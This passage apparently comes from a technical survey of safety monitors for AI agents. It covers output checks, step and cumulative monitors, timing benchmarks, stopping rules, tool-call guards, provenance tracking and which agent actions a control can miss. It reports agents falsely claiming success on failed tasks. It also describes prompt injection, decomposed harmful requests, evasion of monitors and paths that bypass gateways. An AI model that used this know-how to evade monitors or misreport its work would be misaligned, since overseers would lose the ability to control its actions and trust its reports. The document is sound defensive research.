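Sometimes nothing the pipeline produces is harmful, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment with two models. The check of the final output is then always correct, so a more accurate monitor would make no difference.

This can happen without a malicious user. The asthma assistant might leave two separate tables in a shared folder. A check of the final output could reasonably pass the run, and a colleague could combine the tables a week later.

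### A check just before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a compromise in which the monitor still makes a single judgement but bases it on the full trace. The laboratory built the monitor for OpenClaw, an agent that can keep information between sessions and act through many applications. Once the agent has finished working, a small guard model of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters reads everything the agent did and judges it before the user receives the reply.

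The guard is designed to detect a problem and identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. For example, an instruction in a file might lead the agent to issue an unsafe command that could leak private data.

A guard that also reads the trace can address much of what an output check misses. *AgentDoG 1.5* notes that unsafe behaviour may first appear in a plan, a tool call or a tool result while the final reply looks benign. The guard could find the use of a paid database in the trace, and it would have the question needed to understand "row 212". It could also compare an agent's claim that all tests passed with the record of what the agent ran.

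The timing helps only with harm that the reply itself would cause. The guard could stop "row 212" from reaching the analyst, or hold back the asthma report while someone deleted the joined table. But it could not recall an email the agent sent at step ten, restore a database that had no backup, or withdraw a form from another organisation's server. In the Philadelphia case, it might have cut the delay from 72 days to minutes, but the police would still have had a false witness statement in their records.

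Blocking the reply can also make matters worse. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and reports this in its final message, the user needs that message quickly. A guard that blocks a reply should therefore report the agent's actions to the user or a supervisor, since an error message alone could hide the damage.

Some agents also work for long periods without replying to anyone. The risks that *AgentDoG 1.5* lists for OpenClaw include unsafe unattended automation and contaminated memory that persists between sessions. In an unattended run, a check of the reply may come hours after the first harmful action. Blocking the reply also does not remove a malicious instruction that the agent has already saved to its memory.

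The benchmarks for this guard can't show how much harm it would prevent. Even a guard that judged every completed trace correctly would prevent none of the damage if it all happened before the reply. The benchmarks also provide weaker evidence for long tasks, because real runs can include hundreds of tool calls. The main one, ATBench, contains 1,000 traces, 497 of them unsafe, with an average of about nine turns. A version for coding agents averages about 22 recorded events per trace.

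Developers could prevent more harm with this check by holding back outgoing actions as well as the reply. For instance, an agent might queue its emails, and the software would send them only after the guard had read the trace. This works for a report sent at the end of a task, but not when the agent needs a response before it can continue, as when it must submit a search form to see the results. In those cases, a check has to come before the action to prevent the harm.

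## Should a monitor judge each step alone or the whole history?

A check that runs before an action, when the run's outcome is still unknown, can judge the proposed step alone or together with all the steps before it. In the two-piece proof, the cumulative check was perfect and the step check was no better than chance. The difference is much smaller in more realistic traces, where step checks catch most decomposition attacks. Cumulative checks catch more, but they often flag a run before the agent has done anything harmful.

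### A benchmark that measures timing

The most detailed comparison comes from Pramod and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford. Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces:

- 1,165 traces of tasks that arrive as a series of requests, 582 harmful and 583 harmless;
- 582 harder versions of the harmful traces, with harmless requests mixed in;
- 2,828 traces in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947;
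- 1,644 copies of harmful traces that end with the agent refusing.

The series of requests come from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm, and the harmful series typically have seven requests. It contains only the users' side of the conversation, so the open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the tool results. For the planted instructions, the researchers took the opening of recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and Gemma 4 wrote the rest.

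Each harmful trace has three marked messages:

- E, the agent's first commitment to anything harmful;
- O, its first commitment to the overall harmful goal;
- Oₑₓₑ꜀, the first tool call at or after O, or O itself if no tool call follows.

The harm window runs from E to Oₑₓₑ꜀. If t* is the first message whose suspicion score reaches the threshold, the monitor's interval credit for that trace is

1 if E ≤ t* ≤ Oₑₓₑ꜀, and 0 otherwise.

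The average over all harmful traces is the share that the monitor flags at the right time. Recall also counts those it flags too early or too late. Harmless traces have no right time for a flag, so any flag on them is a false positive.

In the phishing trace described earlier, E is message 25 and Oₑₓₑ꜀ is message 68. Only the first flag counts, since in real use it would stop the run. A flag at message 14, where the agent drafts the phishing email, gets no credit because the agent has not yet committed to sending it. A flag at message 71 also gets no credit, because the stolen data has already gone.

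### What history adds

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them language models with different prompts and the other three based on guard models. Four of the prompted monitors are enough to show the effect of history:

- The current-message monitor reads the agent's latest message alone and rates how harmful the action in it is. This is a step check.
- The intent monitor reads the full history after every message, including the user's, and rates the intention behind the tasks as a whole.
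- The action monitor reads the same history, but only after the agent's messages, and rates the agent's current action.
- The extract-and-evaluate monitor works in two stages. One model call picks out at least five suspicious or otherwise relevant quotations from the history. A second call sees only those quotations and the user's first message, and gives the score.

The table gives their results on decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and interval credit are each the monitor's best at any threshold that flags at most 10 per cent of harmless traces, so the two figures may come from different thresholds.

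| Monitor | AUC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| Full history, intent | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
| Full history, action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Extract and evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |

The step check misses about 22 of every 100 harmful traces, while the three monitors that use the history miss between four and seven. The advantage extends beyond Gemma 4, as the intent monitor had a higher AUC than the current-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. Mixing harmless requests into the attacks lowered recall by only one to five percentage points.

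The step check does far better here than in the toy proof because many of these attacks include a step that is harmful by itself, such as sending the phishing email. History matters more when no such step exists. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 120 sessions that its researchers wrote, 95 of them harmful. The monitor caught all 95 critical turns when it had a memory of earlier turns and none when it didn't. With memory, it also raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless sessions, but that sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent of sessions.

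The table also shows that a high AUC does not guarantee a well-timed alarm, since the intent monitor has the highest AUC but the lowest interval credit. *PrefixGuard* (2026), an earlier paper on predicting failed agent runs, measured ranking, recall, warning time and false alarms separately on four benchmarks. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), *PrefixGuard* showed that a monitor can rank runs well and still give no usable first alert when few false alarms are acceptable.

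### Why the alarms come early

Late flags are rare in the Oxford benchmark. Almost all the credit that monitors lose on traces they catch is for flagging too early.

Part of the intent monitor's low score comes from how the benchmark assigns credit. This monitor also scores the user's messages and often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. That flag gets no credit because the harm window opens one message later, with the agent's reply. When Pramod and colleagues ignored scores on messages the agent had not written, the intent monitor's interval credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action monitor's 0.433. In practice, an alarm on that request would be well timed, because the agent would not yet have acted on it.

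Other early flags are on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message that the agent has not yet sent. The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps. Two were on steps that were already harmful, which means the label was a little late, and one was a mistake. A monitor that reads the history can probably tell what the preparation is for, so it gives a high score to a draft that would look less suspicious on its own.

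Whether a flag on a draft is too early depends on what happens next. If the flag blocks the run, it prevents the same damage as a flag at the moment of sending. If it goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer finds an unsent email and may clear the run. For *StepSafe*, a trained guard for agents, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defined the on-time window as running from the first visible sign of risk to the last step where someone could still prevent the harm. Early in that window, their training rewards the guard most for asking the user a question, and at the end it rewards only stopping the action. By that definition, many of the 18 flags on preparation could have been on time.

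The choice of threshold also affects when the monitor first flags a trace. The figures in the first table are optimistic because the researchers picked each threshold after seeing the results. In a more realistic test, they set the thresholds using 58 harmless traces and then applied them to the rest. The next table shows where the first flag landed on harmful traces in that test, again with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

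| Monitor | In the window | Early | Late | Never flagged | False-positive rate per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Full history, intent | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Full history, action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Extract and evaluate | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Here the step check places more of its first flags in the window than the action monitor does. The action monitor's threshold happened to be too low, giving a false-positive rate of 13 per cent. But the step check was still ahead, at 33 per cent against 26, when the researchers averaged over 500 random choices of calibration traces. When they used another model, Qwen3.6 27B, for the monitoring, the action monitor was slightly ahead, at 40 per cent against 36. The evidence that history improves recall is therefore much stronger than the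 evidence that it improves timing.

Extract-and-evaluate has the best timing in both tables, and Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when they saw less. But extract-and-evaluate's lead may be specific to Gemma 4, since on Qwen3.6 27B its best interval credit was 0.484, below the action monitor's 0.514.

A stricter limit on false positives would rule out most of these monitors. With Gemma 4 and at most 2 per cent of harmless traces flagged, the current-message, intent and action monitors had a usable threshold in only one of six cases (three monitors on two kinds of attack). Too many harmless traces scored as high as the harmful ones.

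### Intent or action

The question a monitor is given can matter more than how much history it gets. The intent monitor judged overall intent from the full history, and its AUC was only 0.52 on planted instructions, which the harmless traces contain too. It gave 63 per cent of the harmless traces the top score of 10, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones. The current-message monitor reached 0.921 with no history. History did help the action monitor, which judged the agent's action and reached 0.985.

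Pramod and colleagues also tested an earlier sequential monitor by Yueh-Han Chen and co-authors, who created DecomposedHarm. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each one and stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and co-authors found that a small model with a well-designed prompt outperformed reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Their scoring gave full credit for any flag at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even a flag on the first request.

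The Oxford researchers ran nine of Chen and co-authors' prompts on their own traces. In this version, the monitor read the user's messages and the tool results but not the agent's replies. On decomposition attacks, AUC ranged from 0.839 to 0.960 with Gemma 4. On planted instructions, it ranged from 0.499 to 0.585. Chen and co-authors designed the monitor to catch malicious users, so the low scores on planted instructions show that it does not transfer to that threat, but they do not weaken its results on the original one.

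Pramod and colleagues tested whether the question was responsible by rewriting the simplest of these prompts to add the agent's messages and ask about the agent's latest action. On planted instructions, AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6 27B. The rewrite changed both what the monitor read and what it judged, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. Comparing the intent and action monitors isolates the question better, since both read the full history, and the result supports the same conclusion.

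### When the agent refuses

An agent may work through several requests, recognise that their goal is harmful and refuse to continue. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful traces up to a chosen point and had Gemma 4 write a refusal there. In the strictest version, the agent refuses instead of making its first harmful commitment. It never does anything harmful, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive.

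Monitors that rate actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies on most models, although their thresholds allowed them to flag at most 10 per cent of ordinary harmless traces. They almost always scored the refusal itself correctly, at about 1 out of 10. The flags came earlier, on the preparation that the refused trace shares with the harmful one, and under a rule based on the first flag, later scores cannot cancel an alarm. With Gemma 4, the action monitor flagged 47 per cent of the copies and the current-message monitor 28 per cent, so the history made these flags more common.

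The intent monitor flagged 82 to 99 per cent of the copies on nine of the ten models. On most models it gave the refusal message an average score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal usually names the concern, such as fraud, and a monitor that rates the intention behind the tasks treats this as confirmation of the concern.

Whether these are false alarms depends on the monitor's purpose. A company that wants to find malicious users would want to know about someone who spent ten messages preparing a fraud, even if the agent refused in the end. For a company that only wants to stop damaging actions, the flag wastes a reviewer's time. Its monitor could recommend review only after the agent complies, but then the company couldn't intervene during the preparation.

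### Synthetic traces, uncertain labels and weak adversaries

Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, because without it the model often misinterpreted the requests. This could have left clues in the traces that real ones would lack. To test this, they regenerated 50 harmful traces without giving Gemma 4 the goal. The intent monitor's AUC after the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes an obvious leak unlikely, but the tool results are still made up, and real ones may be messier or less informative.

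The timing results also depend on model-generated labels. Claude Opus 5 chose the first harmful commitment in each decomposition trace, without seeing the stated goal or the original label. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, so the researchers left those out of the timing results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, independently labelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 27. Small differences matter because opening the window one message earlier raises the intent monitor's interval credit from 0.166 to 0.387.

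Human labels would make the timing results more credible. *DreamGuard* (2026) also began with a model's labels where its source datasets had no reliable ones, but two people then independently reviewed those labels and resolved their disagreements. The researchers left traces that did not support a clear answer out of the timing results.

The biggest gap is the lack of an adaptive adversary. In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword parts of 40 flagged traces for each kind of attack, keeping the harmful actions and making up to five attempts per trace. At thresholds matched to the 10 per cent limit, the model evaded the action monitor on one decomposition trace and on none with planted instructions. But it was working with finished traces, and a real attacker could respond to the monitor by getting the agent to act differently.

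Attacks designed to evade monitors are much harder to catch. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the adversary. In ten trials, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent never caught 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks. The recall of 94 to 96 per cent in the Oxford benchmark is therefore best taken as an estimate for attackers who do not know about the monitor or do not try to evade it.

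### Judging without the ending

A cumulative check still has less information than a check of the completed trace, because it cannot use the later steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this limitation in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using mistakes in physics solutions. Three AI models wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard questions: 130 were free of errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. Physicists and AI models labelled the first false step in each flawed solution, and the lead author resolved disagreements.

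Eight models acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions. In one condition, they read the completed solution. In another, they received it one step at a time, with all earlier steps visible, and decided whether the current step introduced the first error. Yeadon and colleagues call the second condition "STEP", but it is a cumulative check as this report uses the term. The monitors did not see the correct answer in either condition.

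| | One step at a time | Completed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| Flawed solutions where the monitor named the exact step | 19.6% | 26.1% |
| Flawed solutions that the monitor missed | 42.2% | 38.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so chance is 0.5. The difference in balanced accuracy is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval for completed solutions runs from 0.605 to 0.666. The drop in how often the monitor finds the exact step is clearer.

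Yeadon and colleagues warn that the two conditions were not matched for cost or information. In the step-by-step condition, the monitor could not see later steps and had to judge each piece of the solution separately. Flagging any one piece flagged the whole solution, so false alarms could accumulate. The prompt also told the monitor to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps, so if it missed an error once, it probably never caught it. The researchers take the result as a sign that monitoring during a run can be substantially harder than judging it afterwards, but not as a measure of how much harder.

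The false alarm rate depended heavily on the monitor. When checking one step at a time, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82 per cent of sound solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3 per cent. DeepSeek's rate rose to 92 per cent when it read completed solutions, so the step-by-step format did not cause its high false alarm rate.

Another part of the study suggests why the ending is useful. When the researchers also gave the monitors the correct answer, average balanced accuracy on completed solutions rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer, but did not improve on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step. The researchers then falsely told seven of the monitors that the final answers in 82 of the wrong solutions were correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the correct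 answer.

The monitors therefore relied much more on the conclusion than on the argument. During a run, a monitor has no conclusion yet, which may explain part of the gap between the two conditions, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. The errors were also honest mistakes in physics, so the figures do not carry over directly to misuse.

Step-by-step checking can also help after a run ends. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a model told to check each step of a finished trace could detect faults that it could not detect from the request and reply alone. But a model that is good at judging finished traces may not be good at judging single steps. According to *StepGuard* (2026), one version of the AgentDoG guard was better than its underlying model at judging whole traces but worse at judging individual actions.

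People also find it hard to say where a run first goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on the exact step. People labelling the Oxford traces might therefore also disagree about where harm begins.

### Turning scores into a stopping rule

A monitor that scores every step needs a rule for when to stop the run. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this to the long-standing statistical problem of quickly detecting a change in a stream of data without raising too many false alarms.

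Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied one of the simplest possible rules. At each step t, a separate model gives a safety score sₜ, where low scores are bad. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that

sₜ < λ,

where λ is a fixed threshold. To choose λ, the developer collects n harmless runs and finds the share R(λ) in which at least one score falls below it. If ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate per run, the developer picks the largest λ for which

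n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Suppose a developer has 99 harmless calibration runs and accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of runs. The threshold may then flag at most nine of the 99, because 0.99 × 9/99 + 0.01 = 0.10. Only the lowest score in each run determines whether it is flagged. Long runs have more chances to produce a low score, but the calibration runs include those chances too, so the 10 per cent limit applies to whole runs, however many steps they have.

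This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With an unlucky set, the true rate could be above 10 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, but it needs a more cautious threshold. Under an exact binomial test, for example, the developer could allow only four flagged runs out of 99.

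Both versions assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If customers start giving an agent longer or stranger tasks, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor could meet it and still miss most attacks. Schirmer and colleagues show how to limit missed detections instead, but the false-alarm rate may then be high. If the scores are poor, no threshold can guarantee that both error rates are low.

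They tested the rule on mathematical solutions and on harmful conversations. It kept false alarms within the chosen limits and was competitive with a more complex method that learns how the scores of good and bad runs differ at each step. On mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than the complex method did. The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. Recall came close to 100 per cent on one dataset with a model trained to detect harm as a text unfolds. With the general-purpose Llama Guard, recall stayed below 80 per cent on conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

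Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the share of a run that passes before the alarm, and treat less delay as better. They do not label where the harm begins, so an alarm on the first message of a harmful conversation would get the best possible result. The Oxford benchmark might give no credit for some of these early alarms.

A fixed threshold reacts only to a single bad score. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used a rule that accumulates weaker evidence. With Sₜ as the risk score at step t, the running total is

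Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5), starting from W₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Three steps in a row with a risk score of 1 bring it to 1.5, so several mildly suspicious steps can trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. Steps with scores below 0.5 bring the total back down.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to an agent that failed 71 of 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent claimed success in 64 of those failures. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent, the rule caught 42 per cent of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. Simply measuring how much text the agent had produced caught 34 per cent under the same limit. These were ordinary failures, and the researchers did not test an agent or user trying to avoid detection.

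Keeping a running total of suspicion scores takes less compute than rereading the history, but it cannot replace rereading. In the two-piece proof, adding up the scores from separate step checks would still give an AUC of 0.5. The monitor can detect that the regions match only if it has a record of which admissions file the assistant loaded, and that step's suspicion score does not contain this information.

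## Can a harmful tool call be stopped before it runs?

A monitor can prevent harm only if the agent has to wait for the monitor's result before acting. Developers usually place that wait just before a tool call runs, while a dangerous plan is still only text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as the point where an agent moves from generating text to operating databases, file systems and other outside systems.

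A call is also easier to check than free text because it has a fixed structure, with a tool name and a value for each argument, such as a recipient or a file path. Ordinary software can check whether the agent may use that tool or whether the recipient is on an approved list. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for checking every access at the point of use, and Wang and colleagues trace the principle to a 1975 paper.

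### From proposal to verdict

A pre-execution guard is a monitor that judges each tool call before the software around the agent runs it. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, built one with a full cycle of feedback and escalation. If the hospital assistant wanted to email its asthma report, the cycle would go like this:

1. The agent proposes a call to the email tool, with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The software holds the call.
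2. The software sends the guard the proposed call, the conversation so far and the list of available tools.
3. The guard passes the call, blocks it or returns feedback, such as "the user asked for an internal report, but this address is outside the hospital".
4. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and proposes a new call. Naik and colleagues allow two retries.
5. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call for good and alerts a person, who receives the whole history and all the feedback.

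*DreamGuard* adds a "hold" verdict for cases where the evidence is weak or the risk has built up over several steps. The guard in *AgentDoG2* (2026) gives a short reason with each verdict and, for an unsafe call, names the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the likely harm. Most of these guards also read the earlier steps, so they are cumulative checks, although developers often call them "step-level" guards. None of them can check the call's result, because the call has not run yet.

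### Training a guard to judge calls

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected tool calls from recorded agent runs and labelled each one safe, controversial or unsafe. They used 2,193 calls to train a guard, TS-Guard, and 7,188 to test it. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call. It writes a brief analysis and then answers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an instruction that a third party planted, and whether the call is safe. During training, each correct answer counted for a third of the reward.

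A monitor may react to planted text even when the agent ignores it, a problem that also appeared in the Oxford benchmark. The separate questions address this problem. The table gives results on 868 safe and 352 unsafe calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

| Guard | Recall per call | False-positive rate per call |
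|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, made for agents | 97.2% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3, made for text | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, made for text | 1.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but would also have blocked most harmless ones. The two text guards missed most unsafe calls, probably because a call such as a bank transfer contains no harmful language. TS-Guard had by far the best balance between catching unsafe calls and allowing harmless ones. But if errors were independent, its false-positive rate of 7 per cent per call would cause at least one false alarm in about half of harmless ten-call runs.

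*StepGuard* describes a smaller guard and a different way to produce its training data. A program generates a run with one unsafe call, then rewrites the run from that call onward with two other endings. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. The program also generates a harmless run that uses the same tools. The unsafe run and its two safe versions are identical before the point where they split, so the guard can't classify all three correctly by treating a suspicious history as proof of an unsafe action.

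After training on about 3,000 such examples, the guard classified 91.1 per cent of unsafe test items correctly but only 69.3 per cent of safe ones. A second stage of training gave more weight to whichever class had the lower accuracy, which raised accuracy on safe items to 78.4 per cent but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4 per cent.

The researchers compared the finished guard, StepGuard, with others on tool calls from *ToolSafe*'s benchmark. On AgentDojo, StepGuard reached an F1 of 93.0, compared with 90.3 for GPT-5.4 and 83.5 for TS-Guard. On AgentHarm, where the user makes the harmful request, StepGuard scored 75.2 and Llama Guard 3 scored 82.3. A guard made for text, such as Llama Guard 3, can do well there because the request states the harm.

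With StepGuard in place, planted instructions succeeded in 1.2 per cent of AgentDojo attacks and 9.3 per cent of those in AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The average success rate across the two benchmarks was 77.3 per cent lower than without a guard, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The loss was much larger on AgentHarm, where completion of legitimate tasks fell from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent as the score for harmful tasks fell from 22.8 to 3.4. The legitimate tasks in that benchmark resemble the harmful ones, so a strict guard blocks many of both.

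### Blocking or feedback

Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard in two arrangements. In one, a flagged call ended the run. In the other, the guard's analysis went back to the agent, which could choose a different action. These are the results on AgentDojo for two agents:

| | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: user tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen2.5-14B: user tasks completed |
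|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Send feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Compared with ending the run, giving the agent feedback reduced protection by less than one percentage point and let it complete many more user tasks. This makes sense for planted instructions, because the user's task is legitimate and the agent can return to it after dropping the attacker's. GPT-4o completed more tasks with feedback than with no guard, since the attacks no longer diverted it. The comparison is imperfect because the setup that ended runs also had a separate filter on the agent's inputs, which may have stopped some legitimate tasks by itself.

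The content of the feedback made a large difference. On another benchmark of planted instructions, 86.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B with no guard. The rate fell to 26 per cent when the agent received only the safety rating, and to 7 per cent when it received the full analysis. This feedback is just text in the agent's context, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to act on it. A safer design would hold the flagged call as well as explain the problem, as Naik and colleagues' guard does.

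Feedback is less useful when the user is malicious, because there is no honest task to complete. Feedback can also leak information. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) cites an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information from refusals.

The very low attack rates may not carry over to other agents. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested TS-Guard with a different agent and ended the run at the first flag. Attack success on AgentDojo fell only from 16.6 to 8 per cent, and completion of legitimate tasks fell from 68 to 61.9 per cent.

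### Ordinary mistakes

Agents also make harmful calls by mistake. Naik and colleagues' benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars, customer service and finance. In 182 of them, the researchers altered the tool results, for example by removing data or planting an instruction. The best combination of model and agent software handled 74.8 per cent of scenarios correctly.

For one such agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, 46 per cent of failures were required calls it never made, such as checking for conflicts before creating an event. Another 22 per cent were needlessly repeated calls, 15 per cent were calls with wrong or missing arguments, 15 per cent were calls to the wrong tool, and about 1 per cent were calls in the wrong order.

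Naik and colleagues built three checks to catch these failures. One tests whether the arguments fit the tool and the context, one looks for required tools that the agent skipped, and one looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. The researchers describe the checks as rule-based, but all three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Fixed rules in ordinary code could spot a missing customer number or a cancellation that comes before the eligibility check. But even if such rules caught every error in arguments and order, they would cover only about 17 per cent of this agent's failures, because the rest depend on what the task needs.

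The checks turned 30 of the agent's 151 failures into successes (19.9 per cent) and two of its 429 successes into failures (0.5 per cent). The gain far outweighs the loss, but four-fifths of the failures remain. This may be partly because the checks run only when the agent proposes a call, so they miss cases where it skips the last required call and goes straight to its reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so the grader may have made some of the same mistakes as the guard, although it agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

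### Good instructions in the service of bad requests

Many agents now load "skills", reusable written instructions for tasks such as uploading a file or recovering from an error. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave harmless skills to agents based on five models and tested the agents on three benchmarks. Success on honest tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. The share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action rose by the same amount.

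In one case, a user asked a household agent to microwave a mobile phone. The agent refused when it had no skills, but when given a skill with a general procedure for using appliances, it recognised the danger and still turned the microwave on. The procedures seem to be the main cause of such unsafe actions. Removing the step-by-step part of the skills but keeping the descriptions lowered one model's unsafe action rate by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

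The researchers added a guard that reads the request, the history and the proposed call, and ends the run if it blocks the call. Scanning the skills for malicious text would not help, because they contain none. The table shows the guard's effect on a Qwen3-30B agent with skills.

| Benchmark | Honest tasks completed | Harmful requests with an unsafe action | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
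| SafeAgentBench, household tasks | 70.3% → 67.6% | 86.7% → 44.0% | 52.7% → 28.7% |
| AgentHarm, online tools | 79.0% → 71.9% | 30.7% → 6.9% | 13.9% → 2.0% |
| LPS-Bench, long computer tasks | 60.0% → 52.3% | 66.2% → 20.0% | 55.4% → 3.1% |

On LPS-Bench, the guard almost eliminated completed harm, but the agent still took an unsafe action on a fifth of the harmful requests. In many of those runs, the guard probably let an early violation through and stopped a later one. Reporting only completed attacks would leave out these unsafe actions. The household results are worse, with unsafe actions on 44 per cent of harmful requests, so a guard that works on software tools may not work as well on physical tasks.

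### Where each argument came from

All these guards require a model to reread the history at every call. Provenance tracking replaces some of that reading with a record of where each argument's value came from. If the assistant proposes to email a table, the record might show that the address came from a downloaded web page and the table from the script that joined two files. The address is suspicious because nobody at the hospital supplied it, and a program can detect this from the record without understanding the rest of the trace.

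The record can also solve the two-piece problem, which a running total of suspicion scores cannot. Suppose the software labels each table with its region when the assistant loads it, and the labels stay attached to the data. When the assistant proposes the join, a one-line rule compares the labels and blocks the call if they match. The rule separates harmful from harmless runs perfectly without a model having to reread anything, but someone must have known in advance that the region mattered.

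Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, applied provenance to planted instructions. For every argument, their system records the value, the earlier calls or user message it came from, and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. It also separates trusted sources, such as the user's own contacts, from untrusted ones, such as incoming emails. A proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

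- A small classifier compares the pattern of calls and sources with past legitimate runs, and allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
- For ambiguous actions, a fixed rule allows sensitive values that are already on an approved list and come from a trusted source.
- A language model judges whatever remains against the user's request, with only a short excerpt of any untrusted material.

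On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3 per cent of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95 per cent of legitimate runs.

The main weakness is that the agent itself reports the sources. An agent following an attacker's instruction could report them wrongly, and Sequeira and colleagues say the reports cannot be fully trusted on their own. The system also does not address malicious users, so it would not catch an analyst who asks for the join.

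Other systems attach security labels to data and use ordinary software to carry the labels from step to step. Wang and colleagues warn that labels are hard to maintain when a model summarises or paraphrases, because a source can still influence the text after its wording is gone. If every summary inherits the strictest label of anything the model read, the agent may soon be unable to act. Sequeira and colleagues report that CaMeL, a system that sets in advance where data may flow, completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn.

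### Actions that never reach the guard

A guard at the tool call can inspect the command that starts a script, but not the network connections the script opens as it runs. Toyoda and colleagues measured how many actions different guards check. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight options for where to put a control, including no control.

To test the placements, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions in every run, without a language model. Seven were tool calls, two were direct network connections, and six were other direct actions, such as writing a file or starting a process. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened, and they compared that record with each control's log.

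| Place of the control | Tool calls over the web protocol HTTP | Tool calls to local programs | Direct network connections | Other direct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway, with direct connections cut off | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local tools also routed through it | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
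| Inside the agent's software | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
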